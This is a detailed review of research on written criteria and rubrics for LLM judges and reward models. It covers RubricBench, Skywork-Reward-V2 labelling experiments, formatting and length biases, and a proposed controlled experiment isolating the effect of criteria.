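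The human-written rubric requires a response to acknowledge that "all cases" is unrealistic, state which queries it supports and which it leaves out, and implement the supported ones. Response B wins under this rubric. The model-written rubric requires particular software libraries that the user never mentioned, a certain programming pattern, and complete coverage. Response A meets these requirements, and Response B fails because it is incomplete.

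The judge wrote its rubric as if the prompt's false premise were true, then applied the rubric correctly. In terms of Pitis and colleagues' bound, nearly all of the error came from assuming the wrong context.

Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response that assumes 3% and calculates a figure. The pattern is clearest on safety prompts, where judges with self-written rubrics were often right on only 25% to 30% of response pairs because their rubrics rewarded doing what the user asked. With human-written rubrics that called for a refusal, accuracy was around 90% or higher.

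Zhang and colleagues compared model-written rubrics with human-written ones item by item. Depending on the generation method, the model-written rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of their items matched no human criterion. The paper calls the unmatched items hallucinations, which is too harsh, since the term would also cover a sensible criterion that the annotators left out. However, a separate rating of individual criteria by Claude Haiku 4.5 also found more faults in the model-written items. It classed 17.9% of them as irrelevant to the prompt, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones, and found more of them to be rigid demands about wording or format.

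### Criteria learned from earlier preferences

If models write poor criteria from a prompt alone, they might write better ones from examples of what people have preferred. *Support Vector Rubrics* describes a system in which a language model draws criteria from labelled pairs, and these are stored in a shared bank of about 1,000. A small neural network learns which criteria are relevant to which kinds of prompt, and training also gives each criterion an overall weight. Later rounds concentrate on pairs that the system still gets wrong or barely gets right.

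For a new pair, the system picks six criteria from the prompt alone. An LLM judge then says whether each response passes each criterion and which response is better on it. The verdict depends on the sign of

score = sum of relevance × weight × judgment

The judgment on each criterion is +1 if only response A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail, with 0.25 added if A is better or subtracted if B is better. Suppose the criteria for the walking tours include "suits the stated reader", with a relevance of 0.6 and a weight of 2, and "has a clear structure", with a relevance of 0.4 and a weight of 0.5. Only the flat tour, response A, passes the first, which contributes 0.6 × 2 × 1.25 = 1.5. Both pass the second, but B has better headings, so it contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.05. The total is 1.45, so the flat tour is preferred.

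With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this system scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% for self-written rubrics and 83.1% for human-written ones. It transferred well to four other judges, with accuracies between 77.4% and 82.4%.

Most of the improvement came from the weights. When the researchers kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%. Using only the top criterion for each prompt gave 81.5%. Evidently, a judge with six reasonable criteria can still go wrong if the minor ones together outweigh the most important one. This system learned which criterion was most important from tens of thousands of labelled pairs.

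The bank is less useful to a project that doesn't have reliable labels yet. It also reflects the earlier annotators' preferences. Its training pairs came from HelpSteer3, one of the sources of RubricBench, and although the researchers removed overlapping text, the system may have learned preferences that the two datasets share. On the three general benchmarks it averaged 87.2%, practically the same as the plain judge's 87.0%, and it did worse on safety.

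The learned criteria aren't interchangeable with the human-written ones either. The two led to different verdicts on 27% of RubricBench pairs, and each was right on about half of those. When one user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the learned criteria favoured a tidy list of suggestions over the finished text, because none of the selected criteria covered whether the response had completed the task. On another prompt, for a short email, a human-written rubric rewarded completeness and so favoured a long reply full of topics the user hadn't raised.

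### Adding a rubric to an overall judgment

In *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) had a judge both follow a rubric and form an overall impression. They used GPT-4.1-mini to extract questions and rubrics from published survey articles in 75 research fields. Most of the rubric items therefore draw on what experts had written about the topic, and the model extracted them without seeing the answers it would later judge.

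PhD-level researchers compared pairs of AI-written answers in their own fields and agreed with each other 84% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with them about 71% of the time when it was asked only which answer was better. A combined method adds points from direct comparisons and rubric ratings. The model compares the answers twice, once in each order, and the winner of each comparison gets 4 points. The model also rates how well each answer covers each rubric item, from 0 to 4. With eight items, an answer can earn up to 32 points for coverage, so an answer that loses both comparisons can still win if it leads by more than 8 points on coverage.

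The combination raised the model's agreement with the experts to about 74% and reduced the gap to human agreement from 12.7 to 9.6 percentage points. The gain is far smaller than in RubricBench. These pairs weren't selected to be misleading, and a model wrote the rubrics with access to expert text, so the result is probably a better guide to what a labelling project could expect from automatically written criteria.

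Coverage scores bring back the problem of length, however. When Yifei and colleagues removed a 250-word guideline, the average answer from one research system grew from 267 to 1,431 words, and its coverage rose from 76.2% to 85.3%. Some of the extra text was presumably useful, but a rubric that only awards points for things mentioned gives longer answers more chances to score and does not penalise padding.

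### Mistakes with a correct rubric

The accuracy of language-model judges on RubricBench levels off at about 85%, even with human-written rubrics. On the 100 pairs that people also judged, Gemini reached 83% with these rubrics and the human annotators reached 92%, so some of the remaining errors come from the model judges rather than the rubrics.

Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that found a rubric violation and then disregarded it. The rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code, as the user had asked. The judge noted that response B supplied only a fragment, then chose B for its better explanation. In another case, the rubric required a real National Football League quarterback and a screenplay format. Neither response named a suitable player, so the judge picked the response that satisfied four out of five items, giving the missing requirement the same weight as any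 other item. When two responses to a question about hydration passed every item, the judge invented another criterion to choose between them.

A project can prevent some of these errors by specifying which criteria are mandatory and how to handle ties. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 research prompts with 2,593 criteria written by people. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and those weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory. A fixed hierarchy like the one Franzone and colleagues used for legal answers goes further, because the judge no longer makes the final choice.

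A judge can also understand a response and still give the wrong verdict because of how the criterion is worded. One HealthBench criterion is met only if a response does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested it on an invented response that contained only follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met, without giving an explanation. Asking the judge whether the response asks follow-up questions, and having a program decide whether "yes" is good or bad, would probably avoid the confusion.

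Language models make errors on plainer criteria too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had Gemini-3-Flash check university students' chemistry answers against yes/no items that human graders had already marked. It matched the graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions. Adding five worked examples raised this to 80.7%, correcting 54 decisions but making 32 correct ones wrong. In earlier work, a much smaller model trained on answers that the graders had marked reached 86.8%. Evidently, a judge can't learn everything about how the graders applied a rubric item from its wording alone.

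Another of their tests included response length among its six criteria. In 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini-3-Flash identified 70% of the responses labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long. A language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a team that adds "not longer than necessary" to its rubric shouldn't assume that an LLM judge will enforce it.

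### Strict and lenient judges

Language-model judges and human experts can also differ in how strictly they apply the same rubric item. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), 25 machine-learning experts checked AI-written research plans against rubrics. They tended to pass an item even if the plan addressed it imperfectly, and passed 73.8% of the items for one model's plans and 79.8% for another's. Claude Sonnet 4 was far stricter, passing only 24.1% of the items for a set of reference plans, although the model that wrote those plans had been given both the rubrics and the original papers.

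The comparison is loose because the plans differed and Claude had to fail an item if the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and well justified. When a jury of three leading models graded with the same guidelines as the experts, its majority verdicts agreed with the experts' consensus only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.297).

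Other studies found the opposite tendency, towards leniency. In ResearchQA, GPT-4.1-mini rated 26.0% of items "completely covered", while the experts gave that rating to 12.3%. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini-3-Flash scored conversations too generously on average. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models gave AI-written answers to a Polish legal examination higher marks than the official committee did, and overlooked many of the legal weaknesses the committee had listed. Goel and colleagues report that small models were too lenient until they had to list a plan's weaknesses before grading it.

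Whether LLM judges are stricter than experts depends on the model and the instructions. Strictness matters less for preference pairs than for single scores, since a judge that is equally strict with both responses can still rank them correctly. But a judge that passes or fails nearly everything will give two responses the same result on most items, so its choice between them will rest on some other impression. The lawyers in JudgmentBench had a similar difficulty with rubrics on which most answers scored the same.

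### Which changes to a rubric help

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested several rubric edits on school essays and on responses to instructions. The human graders had used the original rubrics, and only the language models received the edited ones.

Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order every pair of essays. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, so a tau of 0.5 means they agree on three pairs in four. Because it is based on pairwise order, tau is a natural measure for studying preference labels.

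Adding context and three graded examples raised agreement for GPT-4o on all five traits of one essay task. For word choice, tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. The same additions lowered agreement for Llama-3.1-70B on three of the five traits, including word choice, where tau fell from 0.547 to 0.507. GPT-4o's final agreement on word choice was about the same as Llama's initial agreement, so the examples may have led GPT-4o to do something Llama already did without them. Cutting the number of examples from between 10 and 18 to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on the overall score from 0.437 to 0.387.

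Huynh and colleagues conclude that, across both kinds of task, representative examples and context tend to help and complex rubrics tend to hurt. Agreement also tended to fall when they combined separate scores by counting one essay as better only if it was at least as good on every trait. That rule cannot rank a flat tour with few sights against a steep one with many, though preference labelling usually requires a choice.

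The examples should come from a source other than the judge. Han and Kim, summarising experiments by Sharma and colleagues, report that judges agreed more with people when the criteria included concrete examples, but less after a language model had elaborated on the criteria. This fits the SQL case, in which the model-written rubric failed because it added new requirements.

Asking about one criterion at a time seems to matter less than its advocates suggest. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared checking each criterion separately with checking the whole rubric at once. For three judges, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points on chemistry answers and about half a point on HealthBench. One judge did 5.9 points better on essays when given the whole rubric at once. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found no configuration that helped every judge. Removing the worked examples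 lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 2.7 points for two models and raised it by 2.1 for a third.

### Clearer clauses and the same accuracy

All these studies needed human labels to tell whether an edit had worked. These labels are expensive, so it would help if disagreement among LLM judges could show where a rubric needed repair. Several judges could then grade a sample, and an editor could rewrite the criteria they disagreed on.

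Han and Kim tested this idea in October 2026, having chosen their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. They used five models as judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judges worked on three datasets with existing human ratings: SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench (medical conversations) and USR (chatbot dialogues). They answered 129,770 requests in total, at a cost of about $237.

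The procedure first split each rubric into separate clauses, which the judges applied to a development sample. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most, given the disputed items and the judges' reasons but no human ratings. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. The control was needed to tell whether any improvement came from fixing the disputed wording or from the extra text and examples.

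| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges (alpha) | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The measure of agreement with people differs by dataset, so the figures in the last column aren't comparable with each other.

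On SummEval, editing the disputed clauses increased agreement among the judges, as intended, while the control edits did not. But the judges' agreement with the expert ratings didn't detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither measure met the criteria that Han and Kim had set beforehand. The fall on HealthBench looks significant by itself, but not after correcting for nine comparisons.

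A planned secondary comparison is less favourable to the method. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the targeted edits than after the control edits. The interval for each difference included zero, though only just on SummEval. If the effect is real, resolving the most disputed clauses helped less than tidying up clauses picked at random from the rest.

Han and Kim offer a plausible explanation. When judges disagree about a clause, it has more than one reasonable reading, and the editor has to pick one without knowing which the human raters had in mind. Suppose a rubric for walking tours asks for an "accessible" route. Some judges take this to mean a route without steps, others a route near a bus stop. An editor who writes "starts within five minutes of public transport" will get the judges to agree, but if the human raters meant a route without steps, the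 judges will all be applying a different criterion from the raters.

The experiment is limited because three of the five judges belong to the same family as the editor, each clause was rewritten only once, and the judges scored single items instead of comparing pairs. On HealthBench, the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items, so even a substantial effect would have been hard to see. Failing to detect a change also doesn't prove there was none. For SummEval, however, the interval rules out an improvement in tau of more than about 0.02, which is small next to the gain in consensus.

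### When criteria make judges accurate

These experiments suggest that a written criterion improves accuracy when it gives the judge information about the intended standard that the judge would otherwise have missed. The human-written rubric for the SQL prompt, for example, specified that an honest limit on scope was better than a false claim of completeness. A judge that writes its own criteria gains little because it can only write down information it already has. The same limit applies to an editor that clarifies a rubric without access to anyone who knows what it meant.

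The judge also has to be able to check the criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five judges and three people rated the same items under different rubrics. Agreement between judges and people was 88% of the level among people when the rubric asked for something verifiable, but only 58% and 66% for two subjective rubrics. When a criterion depends on taste, a judge may apply it consistently and still disagree with people.

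Agreement among judges is least informative where the written standard does not specify how to score an answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. The examiners and models agreed closely where the marking rules prescribed how to score an answer. But the rules did not cover how to treat a missing legal citation. On that question the examiners split between two coherent readings, and the models overwhelmingly adopted the one that most of the examiners held. Someone who saw only the models' grades would think that the rules had settled the question.

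Han and Kim suggest that a labelling project can still use the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, and then consult a small set of human labels, or the instructions the original annotators received, to decide what those clauses should say.

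## Training experiments: reward models built from labels made with and without criteria

Liu and colleagues compared reward models trained on labels made with and without written criteria as part of their work on Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of eight reward models from Skywork AI. The result slightly favours criteria, but other differences between the groups could explain it.

### How the Skywork project used criteria

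The project started from 40 million already labelled preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, so its main task was to check existing labels. In the first stage, people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and language models labelled others using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions without human help. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

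For each pair in the first stage, language models wrote five "preference attributes". Human annotators then checked the attributes on a random sample of 500 items.

| Attribute | What it records | Result of the human check |
|---|---|---|
| Task category | The type of request, such as coding or advice | 96.2% correct |
| Controversiality | Low, medium or high | 90.6% correct |
| Objectivity | Whether the preference is objective or subjective | 87.4% correct |
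| Desired attributes | The qualities a user would want in a response | 4.52 out of 5 |
| Annotation guideline | How to choose between these two responses | 4.03 out of 5 |

Only the desired attributes and the guideline are criteria. The other three are metadata, and knowing that the walking tour is a planning task doesn't help anyone choose between the tours. The ratings out of 5 measure how good the criteria looked to annotators, not whether they led to the right label, so a guideline that favours the longer tour could still be rated highly.

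Annotators used the attributes and a written protocol, which gave general principles and specific rules for each task category and each level of objectivity and controversiality. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They could consult language models on other questions but had to make the final judgment themselves. For many objective pairs, a language model had already marked each response as correct or incorrect.

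Liu and colleagues prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators couldn't decide. Many of the other pairs were too ambiguous to label, such as those in which both responses asked the user for clarification in different words. They therefore used their criteria mostly where annotators were least likely to have conflicting standards, although in theory criteria help most when standards conflict. They also acknowledge that having annotators use predefined attributes makes labels more consistent but may leave out minority preferences.

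### What the attributes added

To find out which parts of human annotation mattered, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three sets of pairs under different conditions. They trained a reward model with each set and averaged its scores on standard benchmarks.

| Information given to annotators | Average score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting reward model) | 71.0 | |
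| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, with the five attributes | 72.1 | +0.7 |
| The same, with the full protocol and outside tools | 74.2 | +2.1 |

The reward model scored 0.7 points higher when the labels were made with the attributes, but each condition used different pairs. Before the experiment, the team had trained a reward model on each of the three sets of pairs, and the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The attributes may therefore have added as little as 0.1 points, if the set labelled without them was 0.6 points weaker to begin with, or as much as 1.3, if it was 0.6 points stronger.

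This range doesn't account for random variation between training runs. In a separate test, filtering pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which Liu and colleagues say could be due to chance. In the same test, the gain from human curation was 2.3 points, compared with 3.2 in the table. The two tests may have used different pairs, but the 0.9-point difference is larger than the whole effect of the attributes.

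The largest gain, 2.1 points, came when annotators got outside tools. An annotator who already wants to reward accuracy may not know that a bridge on the route has closed, but can find out with a search engine. This step also introduced the written protocol, so some of the gain may come from its rules.

The gain from the attributes is small compared with the 26 points that human-written rubrics added in RubricBench, but the two figures measure different things. RubricBench scored a judge's verdicts directly, on pairs that were often chosen to be misleading. In the Skywork experiment, the criteria could affect the score only by changing the training data.

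### Hints from the old label

The language models had access to the old label when they wrote the attributes, so annotators who received the attributes may have had a hint about it that the other annotators lacked.

A guideline that hints at the old label can improve accuracy even if its criterion is useless. As a hypothetical example, suppose annotators know the right answer for half the pairs and guess on the rest, for 75% accuracy. If the hints lead them to choose the old label whenever they would have guessed, and the old label is right for 70% of those pairs, accuracy rises to 50% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%. But the annotators would also repeat every wrong old label among those pairs. Their own edits to the guidelines should have removed some of these hints, but an annotator who is unsure may not notice one.

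Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, describe a way to write criteria with the label hidden. A language model works in four steps:

1. It lists the differences between the responses, quotes the relevant passages and marks each difference as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
2. It writes a rubric from the prompt and the list of differences, without seeing the full responses.
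3. It sees the responses again and judges both on each criterion, without changing the rubric.
4. It weighs these judgments and picks a winner.

In the walking tour example, the two hundred steps would be a material difference but the headings would not, so the rubric might require a route without stairs. The model could still favour one response when it lists the differences, but it can't copy the old label.

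In the last step, Chen and colleagues discard every case in which the model's winner differs from the human label. If an annotator chose the tour with the steps because of its headings, this would remove the pair, and its label would no longer train a reward model to favour headings. But the data would also lose a clear example of a well-formatted response that should be rejected.

*CDRRM* (2026) describes a similar filter for rubrics. A language model judges the pair again under the new rubric, and the method keeps the rubric only if the verdict matches the existing label. If that label were wrong, the method would therefore keep only rubrics that led the model to the same wrong verdict.

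Late in the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues concluded that it might have been more valuable to have language models describe how the responses in a pair differ and to annotate those pairs first. They decided against it because of the cost of processing millions of pairs.

### Do better labels make better reward models?

Another Skywork experiment gives stronger evidence that correct labels matter, although it doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on different versions of the data over eight rounds of the first stage. With the original labels, the average score was 72.2 by the last round. Keeping only pairs that passed the checks raised it to 79.0, and adding rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised it to 83.0.

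When language models and a reward model did the filtering without human guidance, the scores were 74.2 without the swapped pairs and 74.5 with them. Swapping a label helps only if the old one was wrong, so the human judgments evidently made the corrections more reliable. All the human-guided versions used the attributes, so the experiment can't show how well people would have corrected the labels without the attributes.

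The difference between keeping and swapping also matters for the earlier experiment. Criteria can raise a reward model's score by helping annotators choose the right response or by leading them to drop pairs that are hard to judge, and the average benchmark score doesn't separate these effects.

### Agreement with the project's own labels

Liu and colleagues also relabelled human-verified pairs in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the original human ones.

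| Source of the new label | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Language models with human curation and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |

This is not evidence that guided language models label more accurately than people. The original labels came from annotators who had the attributes, the protocol and language-model tools. People working without those tools disagreed with 19% of the objective labels, and some of those disagreements could come from errors in the original labels.

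The retrieved examples have a similar advantage. They were pairs that resembled the one being labelled, drawn from the same human-verified collection, so they show a language model how these annotators had decided similar cases, including any unwritten habits. That would help it match their labels even where the annotators were wrong.

The improvement is still useful to a project that wants to extend a trusted set of labels. Human guidance and examples raised agreement by 18 points on objective pairs and 21 on subjective ones. But no two of the four methods differ only in whether they used criteria, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the criteria.

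### The remark about spurious correlations

Liu and colleagues list as one lesson from the project that reward models trained on a mixture of conflicting labels "tend to learn spurious correlations (e.g., pure text format)". This happened in the worked example, where opposing criteria cancelled out and left only formatting.

They add that specifying the preference beforehand can help prevent this, because a developer can then avoid combining conflicting preferences. The specification would help the developer select compatible pairs rather than guide an annotator's choice. They give no figures, so the remark offers a hypothesis but little evidence for it.

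The finished Skywork models resist attractive formatting well. RM-Bench tests this by varying response style. In easy pairs, the better response has the more elaborate style; in normal pairs, the styles match; and in hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style. The table compares four of the new models with an earlier Skywork model.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
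| Earlier Skywork model, Gemma-2-27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B, with swapped pairs added | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The earlier model did worse than chance on hard pairs, and the best new one got 93.5% right. But the first three V2 models in the table were trained on the same 26 million pairs, labelled with the same criteria, and their scores range from 54.8% to 86.5%, so the criteria can't explain that range. The two models with 8 billion parameters differ by 16 points, so the choice of base model matters a great deal even at the same size.

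Adding swapped pairs raised the Llama model's score by another 7 points. The new series also used far more data than its predecessor, as well as outside tools and repeated filtering. Liu and colleagues didn't report RM-Bench scores separately for labels made with and without the attributes, so the criteria may have contributed much of the improvement or almost none.

### Pairs that differ only in what matters

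A pair of responses can be labelled correctly without showing a reward model why one of them won. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) call such pairs underspecified in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. To address this, they take a response from the model they want to train, have a stronger language model improve it while changing as little as possible, and label the revision as the winner.

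For the walking tours, a reviser could take the tour with two hundred steps, replace the steep section with a flat one, and leave everything else unchanged, including the headings. A reward model then couldn't use the headings to tell the two versions apart. This applies the criterion when the pair is made and could help even where annotators would already have chosen the right tour.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts, though filtering reduced three of them to about 29,000 pairs. In two, the winner was the better of two existing responses. One of these used responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model being trained, and a language model chose between them. The other used responses from other models, with existing judgments. The third dataset contained the minimal revisions. The fourth was a control in which the stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, wrote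 the winning response from scratch.

They then trained Llama on each dataset using several training methods. The table shows the largest improvement on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, at any point during training. It covers DPO and APO-zero, a method from the same paper designed to make winning responses more likely and losing ones less likely.

| How the winning response was made | APO-zero | DPO |
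|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision of the loser | +7.65 | +0.55 |
| Chosen from Llama's own responses | +4.65 | +4.00 |
| Chosen from other models' responses | +0.80 | +1.10 |
| Written from scratch by the stronger model | −1.70 | −5.00 |

The most informative comparison is between revised and newly written responses. GPT-4-turbo produced the preferred responses in both datasets, but only the revisions improved the model under these two methods. This supports the idea that irrelevant differences within a pair interfere with learning.

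However, the benefit depended heavily on the training method. With DPO, the revisions did worse than choosing between Llama's own responses. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints also inflates the results, and the average improvement for revisions with APO-zero was 2.93 points. On a second version of the test, the best improvements with APO-zero were closer together: 5.95 points for revisions and 5.35 for choices between Llama's own responses.

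The revisions also changed more than their name suggests. Turning an original response into its revision took an average of 1,108 single-character edits, compared with 1,258 for two separate responses from Llama. In a published example, the reviser corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. The instructions asked for clearer, more correct and more engaging answers, and the request for engaging answers may have led the reviser to add the remark.

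After training on revisions with APO-zero, the model's responses grew by an average of 520 characters, slightly more than the 484 after training on choices between its own responses. This happened even though D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had discarded revisions that changed the length too much. They suggest telling the reviser not to make responses longer.

The prompts for judging and revising named the same three criteria, so these results concern how to build pairs and don't show whether stating the criteria helped. The experiment also trained a language model directly, without a reward model. The same logic should apply to a reward model, since it also learns from the differences between the two responses, but the size of the effect could differ.

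### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared separate ratings on several criteria with direct preferences for the same responses. Annotators first rated each response on the five HelpSteer2 attributes, which include correctness and verbosity. They then said which response in each pair was better and by how much. Filtering left 7,118 preference pairs.

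The team trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the different labels and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with stronger ones given more weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |
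| Helpfulness ratings, then ratings converted to preferences | 92.9 |

The reward model trained on all five attributes scored slightly lower on RewardBench than the one trained on helpfulness alone. The team had chosen the weights for combining the five attributes by trying many combinations on RewardBench itself, which should have favoured the five-attribute model. Separate ratings can still help a developer see what a reward model is rewarding.

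Direct preferences contained information that the ratings lacked. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This may explain why preferences gave results 0.8 points better than converted ratings in the second phase of training.

These differences are small, and the team reported the best of several training checkpoints for each model. When the team kept the 10% of pairs with the most annotator disagreement, the best weighted-preference score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, so filtering mattered about as much as the type of label.

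The experiment compares label formats, and all its annotators had written criteria. The preference guidelines put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, with the shorter response preferred if everything else was equal. Annotators had also rated the five attributes just before giving their preferences. Formatting was therefore an official criterion, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, and in a published example an annotator preferred an answer about photosynthesis partly for its formatting.

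Wang and colleagues also used a language model to check annotators' written reasons for stylistic influences, such as politeness or persuasiveness, and found them in only 5.9%. The team took this as a sign that the guidelines had kept annotators focused on substance. But they counted formatting under coherence, not style, and had no comparison group without guidelines. An annotator swayed by headings could also have written that the response was "clearer" instead of mentioning the headings.

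The reasons didn't help as training data either. A model trained to write its reasons before choosing scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues caution that the dataset was small and the reasons were free-form, so more structured ones might work better.

Finally, one of the written criteria discouraged unnecessary length, but the same labels led to very different response lengths depending on how the model was trained. Before this training, the Llama model's responses averaged 1,729 characters on one benchmark. Training it directly on the preferences with DPO shortened them to about 1,500. Reinforcement learning against the best reward model lengthened them to about 2,200 with one of the two methods tested. Its score on another benchmark, which corrects for length, also rose, so a good deal of the extra text may have been useful.

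### An experiment that would isolate the criteria

No published experiment appears to vary only the criteria used for labelling and then compare the resulting reward models. *C2* (2026) compares judging with no rubric, with a rubric the model wrote itself, and with a rubric from another model. However, the reward model uses these rubrics when judging responses, and the preference labels it learned from stay the same. Huang and colleagues wrote rubrics for every question before labelling their Chinese legal pairs, so they had no comparison group labelled without rubrics.

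A direct test could use about 7,000 pairs, roughly the size of HelpSteer2-Preference, with any existing labels removed. People not involved in the labelling would write the criteria after seeing only the prompts. The researchers would randomly assign annotators to groups, and every group would label all the pairs with access to the same tools.

| Group | What annotators see | Reason for including it |
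|---|---|---|
| Plain | The prompt and both responses | Shows how people label without criteria |
| Plain, repeated | The same, from a second set of annotators | Shows how much labels vary anyway |
| Extra reading | The same, with task information of similar length to the criteria | Separates the criteria from the effect of reading more carefully |
| Criteria | The same, with the written criteria | Tests the criteria |

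The repeated group is necessary because preference labels are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people were asked only for their overall preference and repeated their judgments after three days. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If every judgment matches a person's lasting preference with probability p, two judgments agree when both match or both don't, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.80. At that rate of agreement, about a third of labels would change even if the instructions stayed the same, and different annotators would probably disagree more. The sample is small, though, and the responses differed in how they used a person's history, so labels for other pairs could be more stable.

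Measuring label accuracy would require some pairs whose correct answers don't depend on the criteria, such as code that passes or fails a test. If criteria raised accuracy from 80% to 83%, each group would need about 2,600 independent labels on such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having every group label the same pairs could reduce that number.

The researchers would also have to keep the same pairs in every group's training data. If annotators with criteria discarded more of the difficult pairs, their reward model might improve from that selection alone. The researchers would then train several reward models on each group's labels, using the same base model and settings but different random starting points. In the Skywork experiment, this would have shown whether the 0.7-point difference was larger than the usual variation between training runs.

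Benchmark scores alone wouldn't show whether the reward models relied less on formatting. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) describes a more direct test that reversibly adds headings, labels or quotation formatting to 2,000 pairs of responses. Because the content stays the same, any change in the score must come from the presentation. To test reliance on length, the researchers could pad copies of good responses, plant an error in some of them, and check whether the reward model preferred the longer version.

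Training experiments should compare the effect of features such as headings on reward with the usual reward gap between good and bad responses. More consistent labels can make a reward model respond more strongly to every feature, including headings. If headings add 0.2 points and the better response normally leads by 1 point, headings on the worse response can cancel a fifth of the lead. If the lead grows to 2 points and the effect of headings to 0.3, headings can cancel only 15% of the lead, so they are less likely to change which response wins even though they add more points.

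A smaller test could measure how much written criteria reveal an existing label to annotators. For each pair of responses, a language model would write one guideline after being told that response A had won and another after being told that B had. Annotators would receive one of the two at random. If they tended to choose the response the model had been told was the winner, the guidelines would be revealing the label, and it would be harder to attribute the gain from Skywork's attributes to the criteria.

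The main experiment needn't be expensive. Liu and colleagues estimate that each annotated pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At those rates, if four groups each labelled 7,000 pairs once, the labels would cost between $2,800 and $19,600. Writing the criteria and training the reward models would add to that cost.

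## Training experiments: reward models that read the criteria

In the Skywork project, annotators used written criteria to choose labels, and the reward model learned from the labels alone. A criteria-conditioned reward model also receives the criterion as input, both in training and when scoring responses.

Including the criteria in the reward model's input matters most for pairs whose winner depends on the criterion, such as a flat walking tour that wins on accessibility and a longer one that wins on the number of sights. Without the criteria, the training data contain the same pair with opposite labels, and the model can do no better than predict 50% for each response. Adding the criteria gives the two examples different inputs, so the model can fit both.

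In most recent systems, a language model called a rubric generator writes criteria for new prompts, and a judge applies them. Either part can cause an improvement or an error.

### Pairs whose winner reverses

Pitis and colleagues published an early test of this approach in 2024. They built a dataset of over 20,000 examples in which each pair of responses appears twice, under criteria that favour different responses. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A criterion about verified nutritional facts favours the response that covers nutrition and history, while one about economic impact favours the response that covers the economics of the pizza industry. A second version of the dataset replaces each criterion with a scenario that implies it, such as a student preparing for a business competition.

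| Model | No criterion | With the criterion | With the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
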